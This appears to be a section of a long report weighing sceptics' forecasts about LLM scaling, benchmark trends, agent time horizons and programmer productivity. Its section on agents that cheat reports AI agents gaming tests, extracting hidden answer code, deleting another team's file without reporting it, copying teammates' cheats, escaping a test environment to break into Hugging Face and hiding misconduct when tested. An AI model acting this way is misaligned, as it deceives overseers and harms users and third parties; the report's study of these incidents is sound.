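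Marcus has since made the claim in several versions. In April 2024, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* said there were "numerous signs that we have reached a period of diminishing returns". *Taming Silicon Valley*, published that September, forecast that GPT-5 would be late or disappointing, and added that it probably wouldn't change the world. In November, *CONFIRMED* said that "scaling is running out". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

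Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious about the near future but just as firm about the distant one. In *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable* (2024), they wrote, "There's virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI." They thought a trend gives no sign of when it will end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and airliner speeds in the 1970s, in both cases mostly because going faster no longer made business sense. They thought LLMs might have room to grow a hundredfold or might already have reached their limit. *AI Snake Oil* describes the history of AI as a "ladder of generality", on which instruction-following LLMs are the latest step and an unknown number remain.

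These statements concern three different walls. Marcus and his critics have often argued past each other by switching between them:

- *The pretraining wall.* Spending more on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, might stop paying off.
- *The progress wall.* AI systems might stop becoming more able, whatever the method.
- *The AGI wall.* Scaling might keep helping but never produce human-level general intelligence without new ideas.

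A company could hit the pretraining wall and avoid the progress wall by finding another way to improve its models.

### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. Researchers call this error loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. Loss is zero if the model always gives the right token a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls.

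Kaplan's formula for computing power, when the data and the model's size grow to match, is roughly

*L* = *L*₀ × (*C*/*C*₀)^(−0.05),

where *L*₀ is the loss of a model trained with computing power *C*₀, and *L* is the loss with computing power *C*. Suppose a first model has a loss of 3. This is as uncertain as choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, because *e*³ ≈ 20.

| Computing power | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
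|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 6.6 |

Each row has ten times the computing power of the one before and a loss 11 per cent lower. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power, since 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000. Later versions of the law add a minimum loss, because no model can predict text perfectly.

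Returns therefore diminish even when the law holds exactly. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (November 2024), the economist Scott Sumner illustrated this with an everyday example. Someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks, he wrote, won't learn ten times as much from a hundred more. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that the industry had always known this and planned its models around it. He thought the important question was whether the latest models had done worse than the law predicted. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", as *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?* reports. If he is right, each equal gain in intelligence requires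 multiplying those resources by the same factor.

A small fall in loss can still bring a large gain in ability. Suppose a model is adding two numbers whose sum has ten digits. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90 per cent per digit, that rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent to 90 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI's ostensible emergent abilities are a mirage* describes research by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who think that many apparent leaps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing marking. They are right that the underlying improvement is gradual, but the leap is real for someone who needs the whole sum to be right, such as an accountant.

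Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument against extrapolation is that nobody has a formula connecting loss with particular abilities. The scaling law predicts how much better the next model will be at guessing tokens, but not whether it will be able to translate Icelandic or plan a holiday. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this doesn't show such abilities will stop appearing.

### Orion disappoints

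Marcus had a good case in April 2024, when GPT-4 was thirteen months old. He plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and on Connections, a word puzzle from the *New York Times*. Scores on both rose sharply up to GPT-4 and only slightly after it. He admitted that MMLU scores were getting close to the maximum, where large gains are impossible, but Connections scores still had plenty of room to rise. Several companies had caught up with GPT-4, and none was clearly ahead.

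His charts also count against his earlier essay, which suggested that deep learning might already be reaching its limits. GPT-4 came out a year later, and in 2024 he described it as "vastly better" than GPT-3, so any limit came at least one model later than he had suggested.

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported problems with the next generation of AI models. According to the Bloomberg article that Sumner quotes, OpenAI finished an initial round of training in September on a large model known internally as Orion, which fell short of the company's hopes, particularly on coding questions unlike those in its training. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Google employees described slower improvement than they had expected despite more data and computing power, and that Anthropic postponed Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the best-known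 believers in scaling at OpenAI, told Reuters that the "age of scaling" was over. Other leading companies still sounded confident in TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down?*.

Marcus took the reports as confirmation. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against hype about scaling, but that December, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they and Ströbl wrote that "declaring the death of model scaling is premature". The disappointing runs, they wrote, might have failed for technical reasons, such as the difficulty of training one model across several data centres. They also noted that Sutskever now ran a start-up with much less money than OpenAI, which gave him a reason to say that money was no longer decisive.

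Gwern raised another possibility, that the new models weren't much bigger. By his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about a hundred times more computing power than the model before. By Kaplan's formula, a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21 per cent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11 per cent. If Orion used only ten times more computing power than GPT-4, people who expected another improvement as large as GPT-4 were bound to be disappointed, even if the scaling law held exactly.

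OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then it was competing with a different kind of model.

### Spending more on each answer

An LLM runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so a longer answer takes more computing power. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer uses about a hundred times as much as one that answers straight away. For most of the history of LLMs, nobody had much reason to use the extra computing power, because the extra text didn't help enough. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which the section on reasoning describes, produced models that could make good use of it. With OpenAI's o1 and its successors, developers could therefore also scale the computing power they use for reinforcement learning and the computing power the model uses on each answer.

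Narayanan and colleagues call the second "inference scaling", after the industry's word for running a finished model. They expected it to bring rapid gains in the short term, mostly in mathematics and coding. They found it hard to see how it would help much with translation, since running a model for longer can't reveal the meaning of an idiom that was missing from its training data.

They also pointed out a limit to another way of using more computing power on an answer, which is to generate many attempts and keep the first one that passes a check. They found that in many realistic coding tasks, a slightly faulty checker makes performance peak at about ten attempts and then decline, because each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. For example, if the model can't solve a problem at all and the checker lets through 5 per cent of wrong answers, the chance of accepting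 a wrong one is about 40 per cent after ten attempts and 92 per cent after fifty.

In December 2024 reasoning models were also poor agents. On a test of reproducing research papers' results from their published code, the best agent scored 38 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard LLM, and only 24 per cent with o1-mini, a reasoning model. Narayanan and colleagues thought this would be fairly easy to fix, and that the fix might let agents build complete, working apps from a prompt. They were right about that, as the section on software work explains.

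### An index of ability

Judging whether progress slowed requires a measure that covers several years, but most benchmarks don't stay useful that long. Early models score close to zero on the hard ones, and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with scores on different benchmarks can be compared if enough other models have scores on both. Epoch defined the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only for comparing models, and a score 15 per cent higher doesn't mean that a model is 15 per cent more able.

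Here are some of the models that led their type when they came out:

| Model | Released | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Standard | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Standard | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Standard | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Standard | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 147.1 |
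| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Reasoning | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

The first two rows support Marcus. He described the period after GPT-4 accurately, since nobody released anything clearly better for nearly a year. But his timing was unlucky. He announced diminishing returns in April 2024, and *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI's first analysis of whether the pace had changed, gives that same month as its best estimate for when faster progress began.

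From the first reasoning models in September 2024 onwards, the top score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for standard models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked this against three other measures. Progress had also sped up on two of them, a mathematics index and a measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, but not on the third, WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

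The measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may have been slower elsewhere. A lawyer or a novelist could reasonably report a smaller change over the same two years.

How much of an advance GPT-5 was depends on which model it is compared with. The podcast Keen On America summarised Marcus's reaction as a claim that GPT-5 was barely different from GPT-4.1 and had shattered the industry's faith in scaling. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.1, which is about two years of progress at the old rate. It was 24 points ahead of GPT-4, a bigger gap than the 13 points between GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 of mid-2023. But it was only 3 points ahead of o3, which paying customers had been using since April, so people who followed AI closely had already seen most of the improvement in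 earlier models. Marcus's forecast that GPT-5 would be late or fall short of expectations was partly right, because many people were disappointed, but the disappointment owed a lot to OpenAI's decision not to call any of those earlier models GPT-5.

Epoch's figures run to the end of August 2026 and leave out GPT-6 Astra. No model in them released that summer beat Claude Fable 5, and by mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line, which was well within the usual scatter. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, and METR says the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

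### Does pretraining still pay?

All this progress is compatible with a pretraining wall if the gains came from elsewhere, and some of them certainly did. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying further training, mostly reinforcement learning, to V3, a standard model it had already pretrained. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index and R1 scores 139.7, so DeepSeek gained more than six points, a year's progress at the old rate, without new pretraining.

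GPT-4.5 is the most useful case for judging pretraining itself. It did well for a standard model, scoring 8 points more than the November 2024 GPT-4o and 2 points above the trend line for standard models (a line that GPT-4.5 helped to fix). It looked like a failure because it scored 5 points less than o1, which had come out two months earlier. The bigger pretraining run had produced a better model, but it wasn't the best way to spend the money.

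Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a similar case. Musk said it had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. Marcus offered it as evidence of the wall because it still made basic mistakes, such as inventing an earthquake in Billings, Montana. By Kaplan's formula, a fifteenfold increase lowers the loss by about 13 per cent. Grok 3 scored 8 points more than Grok 2 on Epoch's index, though better methods probably account for some of that gain. The mistakes show that scale hadn't made Grok 3 reliable, but it was still a clear improvement on Grok 2.

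Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, supports Marcus better. *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (Marcus, 2025) quoted the engineer Andriy Burkov, who concluded from Llama 4 that "model and data size scaling are over". Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, below GPT-4.5 and well below the reasoning models. But OpenAI's GPT-4.1, another standard model, came out nine days later and scored 137.5, so Meta was responsible for at least part of Llama 4's weak result.

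Evidence from 2026 is thin because developers seldom say how much of a new model's improvement comes from pretraining. One hint comes from GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026 and which, as its name suggests, is meant to reply quickly. It scored 143.6, which is 6 points more than GPT-4.5, released fourteen months earlier. That gain is slightly slower than the old rate for standard models. The full GPT-5.5 scored 15 points higher than Instant, so most of the recent gain seems to depend on letting models work through a problem. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the two GPT-5.5 models differ, and training after pretraining has improved quick answers too.

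To settle whether large training runs still fall on the curve, researchers would need to know how much computing power each run used and what loss it reached. The leading companies publish neither figure.

### Who gets the credit?

Marcus thinks events have confirmed his essay. In a post on X, he says that it was "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits", and that he had argued that scaling LLMs would not lead to AGI without symbolic tools. He now sees such tools everywhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines an LLM with software that runs code and ordinary rule-based programming that directs the work. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus called it "plainly neurosymbolic", meaning that it mixes neural networks with explicit symbols, and wrote that "scaling is no longer the essence of innovation". Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption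 in AI* adds that these symbolic parts run on ordinary processors, not on the expensive chips that companies buy to train models.

The other reading is that progress never stopped, and that the new methods are also a form of scaling. Altman's rule already counts the resources used to run a model as well as to train it. Epoch found that progress sped up at about the time companies started using much more computing power for reinforcement learning and to generate each answer.

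In 2024 these two readings would have led to different forecasts. Someone who agreed with Marcus would have expected slow gains from LLMs, with companies at about the same level, until somebody added symbolic components. A believer in scaling would have expected broad measures to keep rising at least as fast as before, and the companies with the most computing power to stay ahead.

Scores rose faster than before, as believers in scaling would have predicted. All thirteen models that have held the overall record since September 2024 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Narayanan and colleagues had hoped that universities and start-ups could compete on fairly even terms if model scaling ended, but they haven't done so at the frontier. Marcus was right, however, that companies would bunch together. In August 2026, eight companies had models within about 7 points of the record, or roughly six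 months of progress. The section on economic effects discusses whether any of them can make money in such a market.

The forecast about symbolic components is harder to check. The software that runs an agent's code is symbolic, and Marcus did recommend combining such software with neural networks when that was unfashionable. But programmers have had code interpreters for decades, and connecting one to GPT-2 would not have produced Claude Code. In the test on research papers, the same agent did much better with one model than with another, so the tools didn't account for most of its performance. R1 improved on V3 without using any tools to answer questions. Programs did mark R1's answers during training, and Marcus could rightly call them symbolic checkers, but they are very different from the stores of explicit knowledge that he and Davis proposed in 2019.

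Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as scaling. In November 2024 Marcus defined it as adding data and computing power "without making fundamental architectural changes". A reasoning model has the same architecture as a standard LLM but is trained differently, so using more computing power for reinforcement learning is scaling by his definition. He came close to saying so in February 2025, when he called extra computing power at answer time "a new thing to try to scale", though he also thought it was "probably not enough to rescue the rickety enterprise of generative AI".

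His opponents also have a problem with definitions. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He mentioned making models more efficient, but the slogan at the time was that scale was all anyone needed. Researchers also had to find a training method that made long answers worth their cost. People who now count that method as scaling are using the word more broadly than most people did in 2022.

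### Three walls, three verdicts

The claim about pretraining is partly correct. Several large training runs disappointed their developers, and after 2024 the quickest gains came from other methods. The stronger claim, that pretraining no longer produces worthwhile gains, is unresolved. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are evidence against it, but the companies have not published the figures that would settle the question.

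The claim that progress would hit a wall is overtaken. Marcus can fairly say that his 2022 essay was mainly about something else, but its title referred to deep learning as a whole, and his 2024 charts were about what models could do. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by more than 30 points since then. Narayanan and colleagues did better, because their forecast of rapid short-term gains is borne out. They also expected progress to become more uneven and less predictable. It may well be more uneven, given how much of it is in mathematics and code, but on Epoch's index it has been almost linear.

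Marcus's claim that scaling alone won't produce AGI has held up against the forecasts that gave dates. In 2024 Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025, and nobody had built it by then. Whether the claim holds for all future scaling is unresolved and may remain so. The leading developers now combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, long answers and tools, so none of them is testing whether scaling pretraining alone would be enough. If scaling includes reinforcement learning and computing power at answer time, they are already testing the claim, and the models were still improving in December 2026.

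## Software work and agents

Programming, where results are easy to test, is the field in which AI has progressed the most from answering questions to completing whole tasks.

Of the sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor had the most favourable view of AI's ability to write software. In 2024 they forecast that agents might soon build complete apps. In their 2025 preface, quoted in *AI_SNAKE_OIL*, they reported that AI could already write "even entire applications, albeit simple ones". But they warned that there could be "subtle bugs in AI-generated code" and that for now the rule was buyer beware.

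Bender and Hanna treat AI at work mainly as hype. Their chapter on it is titled "Leisure for Me, Gig Work for Thee", and the book's jacket has "LOL" as the answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs. That answer is advertising copy, and a coding agent couldn't refute it because "all our jobs" includes jobs such as nursing. The jacket also has a complaint that companies are replacing meaningful work with jobs that treat people like machines, which is more a criticism of employers than a claim about AI's capabilities.

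Marcus's claim is easier to test. Looking back on 2025, he wrote that "despite all the hype, agents didn't turn out to be reliable". An agent can be very capable without being reliable, so the two need separate evidence. An agent that finishes a day's work half the time and leaves errors to fix the other half will impress its developer, but a customer who can't tell the good results from the bad will get little use out of it.

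### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks that an agent can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent spends, which is usually several times shorter when it succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark.
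2. It pays professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
3. Each agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

The curve has the form

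*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. METR also reads the curve at 80 per cent.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
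|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 | 3.1 hours |

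GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. METR at first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little more than a threefold rise each year. It now estimates that they have doubled every 129 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold rise each year.

The latest measurement is barely usable. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, though other evidence led it to think the model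 wasn't far ahead of its rivals. By October it had published no horizon for any newer frontier model.

METR's figures overstate agents' abilities in some ways. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people whose completion times served as the baseline were new to the work. A programmer who already knew the project would finish a "two-hour task" in less than two hours. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assess the whole result, not just whether it passes automatic tests.

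The test also has few hard tasks left. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating inflates results on the longer tasks. When METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate.

Fifty per cent reliability is also a low standard. Opus 4.6's two horizons imply that *k* is about 0.6. If the curve kept the same shape at higher reliability levels, the model would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 19 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the 19-second figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the standard rises.

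The failures are concentrated in particular tasks, however. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A programmer who learns to tell these tasks apart can get much more from such a tool than you would expect from its average success rate.

These criticisms are good reasons not to equate a 12-hour horizon with 12 hours of an employee's work. But most of them also applied to earlier models, so they don't account for the trend.

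### Slower with AI, and sure they were faster

Programmers' praise for their tools is weak evidence. *AI_SNAKE_OIL* makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor's preface, citing a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who worked on large, well-known open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most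 chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers afterwards believed it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but even after weeks of using AI they thought it sped them up when it had slowed them down.

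Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings, mostly in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They also spent slightly more time with no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

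Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The developers were an unusual group, though. They slowed down most on the tasks they knew best, and Becker and colleagues think that people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well have been faster with AI.

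The trial supports the sceptics on two points. In early 2025, AI made some expert programmers slower, and neither those programmers nor outside experts could judge its value. But the trial is weak evidence about what the models could do. In the same paper, Becker and colleagues mention early signs that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a fix in these projects but left out documentation and tests.

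### Developers who refused to go without

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

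METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Withholding such tasks makes the average understate AI's effect, provided developers are right about where AI helps most.

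The first trial is a reason to doubt those expectations. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI had probably started to speed developers up, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

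METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about value as well as speed, because people with fast tools tend to take on less important work. A researcher might, for example, build an interactive dashboard that nobody would have bothered with before. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

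Together, these results suggest that AI slowed down some experts in early 2025 but sped up most programmers by early 2026. The size of the gain is much less certain, and its effect on the wider economy is a separate question, covered in the section on economic effects.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude and was about to sell shares, so it had reasons to choose a flattering measure. People still decided what to build, and Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work, so the figure doesn't show that Claude did 90 per cent of the engineering.

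An earlier figure shows how hard it is to turn lines of code into useful work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this meant for research with a standard economic formula,

*U* = *M*^*β*,

where *M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding, and *U* is the increase in each researcher's total output. With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. The eightfold increase shrinks because more code doesn't help with the other half of the job.

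Even the figure of 2.8 is right only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines for a task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves an increase of about 4.4, which lowers *U* to about 2.1. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, like the dashboard. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with it.

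The filing's third-quarter figure is much larger, at over 45 times the 2024 level per engineer. The baselines differ, but probably not by enough to explain a jump from 8 to 45. Kwa's formula would imply that researchers became nearly seven times as productive, which is hard to believe. More likely, the figures measure different things, or much of the new code is worth very little.

Claude's work on formal verification is better evidence of quality. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. One proof shows that certain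 test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Ordinary testing tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that meets its stated assumptions. A proof is the strongest available answer to the warning about subtle bugs, because a program checks it and nobody has to trust Claude. But it only rules out the errors someone thought to specify, so a library proven free of memory errors can still calculate the wrong tax.

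### Marcus on Claude Code

In April 2026 Marcus called Claude Code "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" and possibly game-changing. He credits its mix of neural networks and explicit rules. In leaked source code, he found a 3,167-line file near the centre of the program, much of it a single set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He argues that Anthropic wrote these rules because LLMs are too erratic for tasks that require exact pattern matching.

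The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional programming, but not that its ability comes from that programming. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with only a basic, general-purpose agent loop, the model still reached a time horizon of about 11 hours, with cheating counted as failure.

Marcus's explanation works better for dependability. A rule that blocks a dangerous command blocks it every time, whereas a model that has learned not to use the command may still use it occasionally. But he writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid approach is "not a panacea". He calls the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess", and thinks that trustworthy AI will also need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world.

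### Agents that cheat

An agent can fail its user because it lacks skill, but also because it only appears to do the job. Researchers call this second kind of failure reward hacking. For instance, an agent that has to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests. Training on checkable answers can encourage this, because the model gets the same reward for fooling the checker as for doing the task correctly.

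The security start-up Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from Faisal, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

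| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the low rates add up over many jobs. If a company gives an agent 50 jobs like these, with the same chance of cheating on each, the chance that it cheats at least once is 88 per cent at a rate of 4.1 per cent, and about one in three at 0.8 per cent. Most office work probably offers fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, so everyday rates may be lower.

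Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing another agent do it, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. The increase is more useful than the first figure, because the instruction practically invites cheating. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. This matters for dependability because companies increasingly run agents in teams.

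Some agents have gone well beyond their instructions outside such experiments. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

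Developers have responded. OpenAI reports that, in its test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that, with some safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra overstepped more often than its predecessors (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

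A low score can mean that a model behaves well, or that it recognises tests and hides its misconduct better. For this reason, METR wrote in June that it might become more concerned about future models if they showed far fewer faults. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see.

### Able, but not dependable

Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as able to write whole but simple applications is borne out for 2025, though "simple" is now out of date. They were also right that the field was advancing quickly. Any claim that agents can't do substantial pieces of software work is overtaken, even if METR's time-horizon estimates are several times too long. Bender and Hanna's general charge of hype can't be scored for programming without a specific product and what its seller promised. METR's first trial bears out a narrower version of the charge, since both experts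 and users overrated the tools of early 2025.

Marcus's judgement that the agents of 2025 were not dependable is borne out. The best models at the end of that year had 80 per cent horizons of about an hour, which means they failed about one hour-long task in five, and few employers would keep a person who did that. For 2026 his claim is partly borne out. Horizons at 80 per cent have grown and the best models cheat less, but nobody has shown that an agent can do a day's work well enough to need no review. Marcus's own test of bug-free code, which a later section covers, is stricter still.

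The warning about subtle bugs was also right for 2025, since developers in METR's trial had to clean up so much of the AI's code. It is unclear whether such bugs are still a serious problem, and the answer probably differs between a library with a machine-checked proof and an untested app built in an afternoon.

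## Predicting what will happen to people

Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly imagine programming without AI, but they are much harsher about software that predicts what will happen to people. Their strongest claim in *AI Snake Oil*, made in the first chapter, is that predictive AI "will likely never work" because of "the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior". Progress in chatbots doesn't refute this claim, because the risk scores that courts and banks use are mostly based on decades-old statistical methods.

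### Why they expect failure

Some of their reasons concern the information available to a computer. They imagine three defendants of the same age, with the same number of past offences and relatives with criminal records. A risk tool gives all three the same score. But one is deeply remorseful, another was wrongfully arrested, and the third is eager to complete the crime. Court records don't include remorse or events that haven't happened yet, such as a job offer or a death in the family.

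People also change their behaviour once they know how a system judges them. American officials considered giving kidneys first to the patients a model expected to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have moved up the queue, so the scheme would have rewarded people for neglecting their kidneys. The officials noticed this and dropped the idea.

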